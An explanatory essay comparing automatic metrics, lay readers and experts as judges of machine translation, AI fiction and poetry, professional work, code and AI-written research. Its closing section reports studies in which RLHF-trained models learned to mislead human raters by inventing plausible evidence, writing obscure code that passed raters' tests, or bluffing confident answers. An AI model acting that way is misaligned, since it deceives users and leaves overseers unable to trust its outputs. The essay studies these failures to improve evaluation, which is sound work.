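COMET-22, a widely used trained metric, turns the source, the translation and a human reference into lists of numbers that represent their content and combines them into one score. CometKiwi does much the same without a reference. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, note that the developers trained both on human direct-assessment scores, mostly from earlier WMT tests.

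Training brings the metric's predictions closer to the human scores, so it ends up predicting roughly the average score such raters would give. Suppose raters deduct 30 points for a mistranslation when they notice it. The metric should learn to deduct about 6 points if a fifth of the raters notice, and 24 if four-fifths do.

Google trained its translation metric MetricX-25 on both direct assessment and MQM ratings. Because the two methods produce different scores, the developers labeled each training example with the method used. Anyone who uses the metric has to choose which kind of human rating it should predict.

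A language-model judge works from written instructions. In 2025, WMT's organizers gave 12 general-purpose models the source, the translation and a prompt resembling the ESA instructions, and asked for a score. These models had not been trained specifically to rate translations. But developers of such judges often try several prompts and keep the one whose scores best match human ratings, so human raters still influence the scores.

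### What automatic judges offer

Automatic judges cost far less than human raters. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 translated the main 2025 test, roughly 10,000 segments across all language pairs, for about $32. Scoring the translations should cost a similar amount, since the model would read more text but write much less. By the estimate in *Beyond Prompts*, professional translators would charge about $48,900 to rate that many segments once.

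A trained metric also applies the same standard to every system, whereas human raters differ greatly in severity.

A language model can read a whole document and may notice that it uses three different names for the same app. Many trained metrics can't, because they were built to score single sentences. One 2025 entry, SEGALE-QE, splits a document into sentences, scores each one and averages the results. Another, ROBERTA-LS, was trained on longer passages, but these were made by joining neighboring segments and averaging their existing scores. If the original raters missed an inconsistency between two segments, the average won't reflect it either.

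The best early evidence for trained metrics came from the 2020 translations that Freitag and colleagues had professionals rate with MQM. Nearly all the automatic metrics ranked the machine systems more like the professionals did than WMT's own human raters had. The measure was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

For English to German, the metrics' average tau was 0.637, but it fell to 0.123 when the researchers added human translations to the outputs being ranked. For Chinese to English, it fell from 0.443 to 0.159.

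These figures imply the metrics were very bad at comparing human translations with machine translations. The seven English-to-German machine systems form 21 pairs, and a tau of 0.637 means the average metric ordered about 17 of them correctly. Adding two human translations brings the total to 36 pairs, of which it ordered about 20 correctly. If its ranking of the machines did not change, it correctly ordered only about 3 of the 15 pairs that included a human translation. The professionals had ranked both human translations above every machine, so the average metric must usually have ranked the machines higher.

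The average includes simple metrics such as BLEU, and one of the human translations was a deliberately heavy paraphrase, which would score poorly on metrics that measure similarity to a reference. Current automatic judges may do much better. But the result shows that a metric can be more useful than crowd raters for choosing between translation systems and still be wrong about whether those systems match human translators.

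### Human raters in the same ranking as metrics

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) asked whether automatic judges now rate translations as well as people do. WMT ranks metrics by their agreement with one set of professional MQM ratings. The researchers added other people's ratings of the same translations to this ranking, as if they came from additional metrics.

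The researchers used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. WMT often divides the work among several raters, so the same person could have contributed to both the standard and the ratings compared with it, which would inflate the agreement between the two. To prevent this, the researchers kept only segments for which they could divide the raters into groups with no members in common. This left 145 to 1,065 segments per test set.

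They measured agreement in two ways. The first, soft pairwise accuracy, checks whether a judge ranks whole systems as the professionals do, and with similar confidence. For each pair of systems, the judge's score is:

1 − |p from the judge's ratings − p from the professionals' ratings|

Here p comes from a significance test and is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if the ratings don't show which is better. If p is 0.02 from the professionals' ratings and 0.10 from the judge's, the judge scores 0.92 for that pair. The second measure is how often the judge orders two translations of the same segment as the professionals did, including ties.

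The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Test | Rater or judge | Agreement on systems | Agreement on segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | Other professionals using MQM | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| | BLEURT-20 (metric) | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| English to German, 2022 | Other professionals using MQM | 94.5 | 55.6 |
| | MetricX-23-XXL (metric) | 92.3 | 59.3 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | Other professionals using MQM | 95.2 | 52.9 |
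| | XCOMET-Ensemble (metric) | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | People using ESA | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| | CometKiwi-XXL (metric) | 86.1 | 67.2 |

The professionals using MQM consistently ranked at the top only in 2020. In later tests, automatic metrics often equaled human raters at judging systems and beat them at judging individual segments. By the field's usual standard, these metrics had reached human parity at judging translations.

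Proietti and colleagues still consider that claim premature. The segment measure may favor metrics, which give finely graded scores, over people, who tend to give round numbers or count errors. Some human ratings were probably poor. In the 2023 English-to-German test, most of the human raters did no better than metrics as simple as BLEU, although that test had only 145 segments. The translations may also have been too easy to judge. In one comparison, a metric that was given only the translation, and so couldn't check its meaning against the source, matched the human ESA raters on systems and beat them on segments.

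They also point out that a metric may agree with the professionals who set the standard because it has learned their particular habits. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the professional who sets the standard picks the better of two translations 80 percent of the time. A second professional picks it 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

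0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

Now suppose a metric copies the first professional's choice 85 percent of the time, regardless of whether that choice is right. It picks the better translation in:

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%

The metric would rank 11 points above the second professional even though it is right much less often. A judge who never made a mistake would agree with the standard only 80 percent of the time and would also rank below the metric.

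### Whose errors the judges find

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov and colleagues also compared two automatic judges with the three groups who had marked errors in the same English-to-Russian translations: WMT's hurried raters, the more careful in-house raters and the professional translators. One automatic judge was XCOMET-XXL, a trained metric. The other was GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model, here GPT-4o, to mark errors.

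| Share of errors found by | Marked by WMT raters | Marked by in-house raters | Marked by professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL | 81% | 36% | 33% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 85% | 49% | 44% |
| WMT raters | – | 25% | 21% |
| In-house raters | 88% | – | 52% |
| Professional translators | 90% | 65% | – |

GEMBA-MQM looks almost as thorough as the professional translators when the WMT raters set the standard, but the same output misses more than half of the errors when the professionals set it. A claim that an automatic judge matches people therefore means little unless it specifies which people.

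The figures in the first column are too high because segments in which WMT's raters marked no errors count as perfect matches. Segments averaged 0.65 marked errors, so at least 35 percent had none. In the remaining segments, GEMBA-MQM can have found at most (0.85 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65, or about 77 percent, of the marked errors, and XCOMET-XXL at most about 71 percent. Even so, each metric found a far smaller share of the professionals' errors.

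The table also ignores false alarms, so a judge that marked every word as wrong would score 100 percent. With that caveat, both automatic judges found more of the professionals' errors than WMT's human raters did. Replacing the hurried raters with GPT-4o might have improved the evaluation, but replacing the professionals would probably have made it worse.

### Systems tuned to the metrics that score them

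A translation system can produce many candidate translations and use a metric to choose one. Eleven teams at WMT in 2025 reported using Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others according to a metric. Other teams used quality estimation, which scores each candidate without a reference translation.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favors candidates that the metric overrates. If 100 candidates are equally good and the metric's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the system would appear to gain 10 points without improving. In practice, candidates also differ in quality. If their quality varies as much as the metric's errors do, about half the apparent gain is real.

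In August 2025, before the human ratings were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favor systems that choose translations in this way. The ranking combined scores from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with three trained metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in all but one language pair.

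Human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably lower than the best systems. Its best result was a share of the top three places for English to Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT's entry lists training on preferred translations but doesn't list using a metric to choose among candidates. The training could have the same effect as choosing with a metric if a metric had selected the preferred translations.

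Lavie and colleagues left such systems out to test how much they distort the metrics' results. The table shows how closely, on average, the judges' rankings of systems agreed with those from human ratings. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Judge | All systems | Without metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| TASER (reasoning model, no reference) | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | 0.789 | 0.786 |
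| MetricX-25 (trained metric) | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 (trained metric) | 0.709 | 0.770 |

Two of the best-known trained metrics gained about 0.05 or 0.06, while the reasoning model and the simple overlap measure hardly changed. Developers would produce this pattern if they tuned their systems to trained metrics. Many automatic rankings still resembled the human one overall, and GPT-4.1's agreement was 0.849, but a ranking that is mostly right can still put the wrong system first.

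In 2025, WMT's organizers also used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate, so people might never have rated a good system that the metrics undervalued. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obviously bad ones. It still planned to rank automatic judges by their agreement with human scores. WMT said any references supplied to the judges would be edited or automatically selected machine output, so a judge that rewards similarity to them could favor systems that make the same translation choices.

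### Judges that reason before scoring

Newer judges write out an analysis before they give a score. For example, in *TASER*, Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 detailed instructions on what to look for in a translation. On WMT's 2024 test, o3's ranking of translation systems had an agreement score of 0.872 with professional MQM ratings, compared with 0.861 for the best earlier metric. Asking the model to reason for longer didn't help.

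The 2024 data may have been in o3's training material, as the researchers acknowledge. But TASER also did well on the new 2025 test, so memorization probably doesn't explain its scores. It's less clear that the reasoning helped. Without references, TASER scored 0.833 at the system level and 0.499 at the segment level in 2025, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt scored 0.849 and 0.489. The two judges used different models, so the comparison is rough.

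A written analysis lets people check why a judge preferred one translation. In *TransEvalnia*, Sproat, Zhao and Jones (2025) had a language model divide each translation into passages and assess their accuracy, terminology, grammar, suitability for the audience, invented content and omissions. Professional translators mostly accepted the assessments, and their own scores correlated well with the model's. But they scored each translation after reading the model's assessment, which may have influenced them.

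The model's choice between translations also depended on the order they appeared in, which can create a false lead. If a judge can't tell two translations apart but picks the second one 60 percent of the time, a machine translation that always comes second will beat an equally good human one by 60 to 40.

Sproat and colleagues found that the problem was worst when the model ranked the translations without any analysis. Assessing each translation separately before ranking them reduced it. Interleaving the assessments generally worked best, with accuracy for both translations placed together, then terminology for both, and so on. Scoring each translation alone avoids the problem entirely, but those scores were generally worse at identifying the better translation. Evaluators can also run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory answers as ties.

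### Judges that favor their own output

A language model may give high scores to translations that resemble what it would have written. One 2025 judge, UvA-MT, has this tendency by design, because it scores a translation by the average likelihood that the model assigns to its words. The same model also competed as a translator, so it scored its own translations. The judge's agreement with human ratings of translation systems was 0.466, lower than the 0.509 of a metric that scores the source text without using the translation. Likelihood could be a poor measure of quality, so self-preference may not be the cause of the low agreement.

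GPT-4.1 and Command A were also both judges and competitors in 2025. A high score from a judge for its own translation isn't proof of bias, because the translation may be good. Researchers can estimate self-preference by comparing the judge with human raters:

self-preference = judge's lead for its own output − human raters' lead for the same output

If human raters score a model's translations 2 points above a rival's and the model scores them 5 points above, its estimated self-preference is 3 points. This estimate depends on the raters. If they overlook errors in the rival's translations that the model correctly penalizes, its more accurate scoring will look like self-preference.

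An automatic judge can also score a translation unfairly because it handles the language poorly. Command A scored the 2025 Icelandic human translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, whereas professional translators rated that translation well above every machine translation. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that Command A underrated it because its developers hadn't optimized the model for Icelandic. They didn't use these judges to assess the human translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that automatic scores were reliable for those languages.

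## Expert and lay judges of AI writing, professional work and research

A translation's source text determines much of what a correct version must contain. Short stories, business reports and research papers have no equivalent, so their judges have more room to disagree. As in translation, experts in these fields often rate AI output lower than other judges do, but in some recent tests they preferred the AI's work to a human's.

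### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people and language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The human writers were 28 people from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. The writers and the models received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage.

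The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own passages. The researchers recruited another 516 readers with college degrees but no special training in literature. Each reader saw a human passage and an AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose either the one that was better written or the one that better captured the author's style. For the style comparisons, readers also saw an original passage by that author.

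In the first test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the instructions alone. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look larger than it is. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI passage, the ratio in this study is:

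odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ p) = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned model's style therefore means that they chose the AI passage 74 percent of the time, not eight times out of nine. The table converts all the ratios this way.

| AI passages | Question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions alone | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
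| From instructions alone | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| From fine-tuned models | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| From fine-tuned models | Better written | 58% | 70% |

When the models worked from instructions alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the writing quality of the human passages, while the general readers had a modest but significant preference for the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained writers still favored them less than the general readers did, but the difference between the groups on writing quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12.

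General readers agreed little with one another, with a kappa of about 0.1 in the first test, compared with 0.41 to 0.58 for the trained writers. Random choices pull results toward 50 percent, which might explain why general readers saw no difference in style between people and prompted models. But random choices would not explain why general readers favored the fine-tuned models more strongly than the trained writers did.

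The trained writers' result on the quality of the fine-tuned passages is less certain than the general readers'. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 63 percent, and it is based on 270 judgments of only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the AI's writing came out ahead for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count combines the two groups, and general readers made seven-eighths of the judgments.

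The fine-tuned models outperformed talented writers who were imitating someone else, which doesn't show that they could outperform Han Kang. Those writers might have done better in their own style. The passages were also too short for readers to notice a character who changes inexplicably between chapters or a plot that goes nowhere.

### Why the trained writers' preference changed

Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, identified 97 percent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned ones. The trained writers liked prompted passages less when Pangram rated them as more likely to be AI-generated. This relationship was much weaker among general readers.

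One explanation is that the trained writers disliked bad writing. The prompted models used many clichés, and fine-tuning removed most of them. But the density of clichés accounted for only about 16 percent of the link between the program's scores and the trained writers' choices. Another possibility is that they recognized AI output and marked it down for that reason. Their preference for the fine-tuned text would then be partly due to its being harder to recognize as AI output.

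As with translators, hiding the author's name doesn't prevent such guesses. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that medical experts and humanities experts could both identify ChatGPT's essays effectively. They recognized the essays by their style, whether or not they knew the subject. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask readers to guess each passage's origin after choosing the one they prefer, and check whether wrong guesses change their preferences.

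### Poetry and people who seldom read it

General readers also preferred AI output in Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024). The researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling these poems from real ones by the same poets.

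In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the researchers told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing about the authors. The third group rated the AI's poems more favorably than the human ones. Readers told that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings than those told that people had, regardless of who actually wrote them.

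This experiment has no expert group comparable to the MFA writers. The computer scientist Davis (2024) points out in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that about 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. The more experienced ones were no better at guessing who had written a poem, but their experience didn't amount to professional training. The 696 readers' ratings also covered only ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT, so they are precise measurements of a very small sample.

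Davis read the whole collection and found the AI's poems banal and nearly uniform in form. Almost all were in regular meter, and most had four-line stanzas with a simple rhyme scheme. A rule based on these features would correctly classify about 88 percent of both the AI and the human poems. One supposed imitation of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, and an imitation of Emily Dickinson began with a stanza she had written, so readers who admire those lines are admiring a human poet's work.

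Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts preferred the AI's poems because they were easier to understand, and sometimes mistook the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence. Davis agrees, and adds that the choice of poets contributed, since T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath did not write for a mass audience. Poems by Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost might have been more popular with the same readers.

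### Professional work judged by people in the same occupation

OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and covers practical work such as spreadsheets, presentations and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced the human versions. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

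Other professionals in the same occupation graded a sample of 220 tasks. They read the request and any reference files, then ranked the unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than most translation raters spend on a segment. A win means that a grader preferred the AI's work to one experienced professional's work on the same request.

OpenAI's main figure adds ties to wins, which affects how to read it. Suppose the AI and the professional are equally good and a share t of comparisons end in ties. The remaining comparisons should split evenly, so the AI's score will be:

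wins or ties = t + (1 − t) ÷ 2 = (1 + t) ÷ 2

If 20 percent of comparisons are ties and ties count as wins, two equally good workers would each score 60 percent, not 50. An AI score below 50 percent means the human did better, however many ties there were.

| Model | Wins or ties against the professional |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (best in the 2025 paper) | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
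| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The first figure comes from the 2025 paper, the GPT-5.2 figure from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, and the rest from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). GPT-5.5's score means the professional's work won 15.1 percent of the comparisons. Unless nearly 70 percent ended in ties, graders preferred the AI's work more often than the human's. The GPT-5.5 announcement doesn't report the number of ties or identify the graders. If OpenAI kept the 2025 paper's method, the graders were experienced professionals, and this is a clear case of experts preferring AI output.

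Later announcements don't update that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no GDPval result, and its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results from GDPval-AA v2, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted from the same tasks. GDPval-AA v2 uses Elo scores, like those in chess, which rate models relative to one another and don't by themselves show how any model compares with a professional. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Astra to Sol about 44 percent of the time.

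Professional graders disagreed fairly often. In the 2025 test, two of them agreed 71 percent of the time. OpenAI asked new experts to examine the cases in which GPT-5 had lost, and about 23 percent of their ratings favored the AI's work. The company didn't do the same for GPT-5's wins, some of which would presumably have become losses.

The new experts rated about half of the losing work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", meaning the work would do serious harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis. A win rate, like a ranking of translations, counts a catastrophic answer the same as a slightly weaker one.

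Appearance also influenced the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in 2025 because its documents and slides looked good, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48 percent of comparisons involving PowerPoint files but only 14 percent of those involving plain text. Different occupations use these formats, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. But when OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its formatting and other details, its win rate rose by 5 points. Good formatting is part of making a presentation, just as fluency is part of translating, but judges can let either one outweigh errors that matter more to the reader.

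GDPval's instructions also gave the AI all the necessary context, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client wants and where the data is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. A win in GDPval is therefore evidence only about well-specified tasks, which are just part of a professional's job.

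### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Unlike translators, software developers can write tests that automatically run their work and check whether it produces the right results. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, AI systems try to fix 500 real problems in open-source projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. But the projects' maintainers also reject changes for reasons the tests don't cover.

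METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes meant to solve 95 problems, including all 265 that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know which changes were AI-generated.

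On average, the five AI models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted the models' solutions to only about 21 percent. They rejected some solutions for poor style or for not following the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not really fix the problem.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes, even though each project had once accepted them. To avoid holding the AI to a standard that accepted human work doesn't meet, METR divides the AI's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68 percent. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would therefore score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the AI's scores based on maintainers' decisions were about 24 points lower than its scores based on tests.

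The comparison with human developers was unequal because they had usually revised their changes after feedback, while the AI had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current systems may do considerably better in maintainers' reviews as well as on tests.

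Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers examined 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed. Most of the disagreement was over code that passed the tests but that experts would not approve.

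### Research judged by people who had answered the same question

A research paper is harder to judge than a code change because a reviewer has to decide whether the question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used judges with unusually detailed knowledge. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

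Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming without human help. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts. One problem, familiar from claims of human parity, was that the agents ran experiments too small to detect an effect and then presented the lack of an effect as a finding.

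The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way to answer each question, so they may have been biased against the agents' approaches. But the agents requested dozens of AI reviews during their work, and none recommended acceptance. The original authors later raised many of the same faults as the AI reviewers. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

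Less specialized reviewers have sometimes accepted AI-generated papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. An AI-generated paper also got into the main program of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped prepare the manuscript. These cases don't show that the original authors were stricter than blind reviewers would have been with the same papers, because workshops usually have lower standards than NeurIPS and the AI systems were different.

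Blind review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the ones that are accepted, and blind reviewers can't know how many others were rejected. Even if a weak paper has only a 10 percent chance of acceptance, at least one of ten independent submissions will be accepted about 65 percent of the time.

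Two papers are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed, and stronger models have appeared since. Expert opinion also matters less in some fields because a computer can check whether a result is correct. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 announcement that an internal version of the model had helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern the patterns that must appear in large networks. The proof-checking program Lean verified it, though mathematicians may still disagree about how interesting the theorem is.

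### Whose preference counts

Experts' judgments of a novel or a poem don't automatically outweigh those of general readers. Most novels are for general readers, and publishers have good reason to care what they enjoy. Chakrabarty and colleagues want to know whether AI-generated books will take sales from human authors, and they regard college-educated general readers as broadly representative of book buyers. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 participants preferred AI passages to human ones.

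The blog Marginal Revolution (2024) similarly argues that readers' poor taste doesn't make the poetry experiment's result much less important. Davis considers a real Walt Whitman poem incomparably better than ChatGPT's cheerful, shallow imitation, but accepts that preferring the imitation may be perfectly reasonable.

These arguments are convincing if the aim is to predict what people will enjoy. They are weaker if the work has faults that harm people who don't notice them. Someone who uses an app never sees its code but will still suffer if it loses their data. A patient may find a mistranslated drug label clear and take the wrong dose. In such cases a lay person's approval is little evidence of quality, even though the work is for lay people. A cliché in a poem is different, because a reader who doesn't recognize it may lose nothing. A translated novel falls in between, since readers can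 enjoy it but miss out on things in the original that they would have liked even more.

A reader's quick choice may also not predict what they would value later. Porter and Machery argue that the human poems are worth studying in a way that the AI poems may not be. Their participants had little reason to study the poems, and the readers in the fiction experiment saw only short passages. Researchers could test this by asking general readers to reread the texts a week later and choose again. If their preferences moved toward the experts', the original disagreement would have been due partly to time and attention, not only to taste.

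The poetry result has a precedent from 1929, when the critic I. A. Richards published students' comments on 13 poems they had read without the poets' names. Davis recounts that some students dismissed poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins and praised much weaker ones. The students may have been poor judges, or readers' admiration for famous poets may depend a good deal on seeing their names. The second possibility is a reason to take blind preferences seriously even when experts find them embarrassing.

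But general readers don't share a single taste that could serve as the standard. In the first fiction test, any two of them chose the same passage only a little more than half the time. The AI's 57 percent share of their choices for writing quality is therefore an average across readers who often disagreed. A literary publisher's customers may have tastes closer to those of the trained writers.

Blind comparisons also leave out information that buyers may have, such as who wrote a book and what it costs. The poetry readers gave lower ratings when they thought AI was the author, so a label on the cover might make an AI-generated novel less appealing, though a lower price could make it more so. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, compared with $25,000 for their human writers, although the AI text would still need extensive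 editing to become a book. They did not test whether readers would still choose the AI passages if they knew AI had written them.

In software and research, the experts are often the audience. A maintainer who accepts badly organized code will have to work with it for years, and the researchers who reviewed the agents' papers were looking for answers they could use. Their standards may be idiosyncratic, but lay people's preferences would not represent the audience any better, because lay people have no use for the code or papers.

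## What this implies for overseeing AI

Developers also use human ratings to train AI systems, so errors that raters overlook can affect how a system behaves as well as how good it appears. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Because people couldn't rate every answer the model produces during training, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters don't notice a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to give high marks to answers that contain it, and training does nothing to remove the error.

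Training can even make such errors more common. Suppose raters give 90 points to a confident correct answer, 10 to a confident answer they recognize as wrong, and 40 to an admission that the model doesn't know. A wrong answer that they don't recognize also gets 90. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right and s is the share of wrong answers that raters notice, a confident answer earns on average:

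expected rating = 90 − 80 × s × (1 − p)

Suppose a model would get certain questions right only a quarter of the time. If raters notice 90 percent of its wrong answers, guessing scores 36 points, and the model does better by saying it doesn't know. If they notice only 20 percent, guessing scores 78 points, and training will teach the model to bluff.

### Training on hurried ratings

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The team asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program.

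The team used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The team rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because in a pilot study the students had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

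| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the raters hadn't become lazier. The question-answering model had become better at inventing plausible evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the students' tests.

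Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In roughly 87 percent of cases, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

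Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages and a newer model, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas accuracy stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment. When they cut the passages as in the original, accuracy remained close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step may therefore explain part of the difference between the experiments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

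The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of how much normal training misleads people. They are more relevant when whoever supplies the reward can't check the facts. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these models misled raters far less often. The quality of the reward evidently matters a great deal, so developers have reason to care who rates the answers and what the raters can see.

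*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction, with more than 80 percent of responses receiving the top rating. In a test based on product sales, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have seen a clear improvement and missed these problems.

### Five recommendations beyond translation

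Läubli and colleagues' 2020 study gives five recommendations for comparing human and machine translation. Researchers should hire professional translators as raters, have them evaluate whole documents, and ask about fluency as well as accuracy. They should also avoid heavily editing the human reference for fluency, and use source texts originally written in the source language. Läubli and colleagues note that their evidence came from a few raters, one language pair and news articles.

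No experiment has tested all five on other kinds of work, but each has a reasonable counterpart.

| Translation | Code | Medical answer | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators as raters | Maintainers of the project | Clinicians who treat the condition | Researchers who have worked on the question |
| Whole documents | The change and the program it affects | The whole conversation and the patient's history | The report with its data, code and failed experiments |
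| Fluency as well as accuracy | Readability as well as test results | Whether the patient will understand it and act safely | Whether the argument is clear and its uncertainty visible |
| No heavy editing of the reference | A working change, not one simplified for a tutorial | A doctor's full answer, not a shortened leaflet | The full paper, not a press release |
| Original source texts | Bug reports as users wrote them | Questions in patients' own words | Questions that nobody has yet answered |

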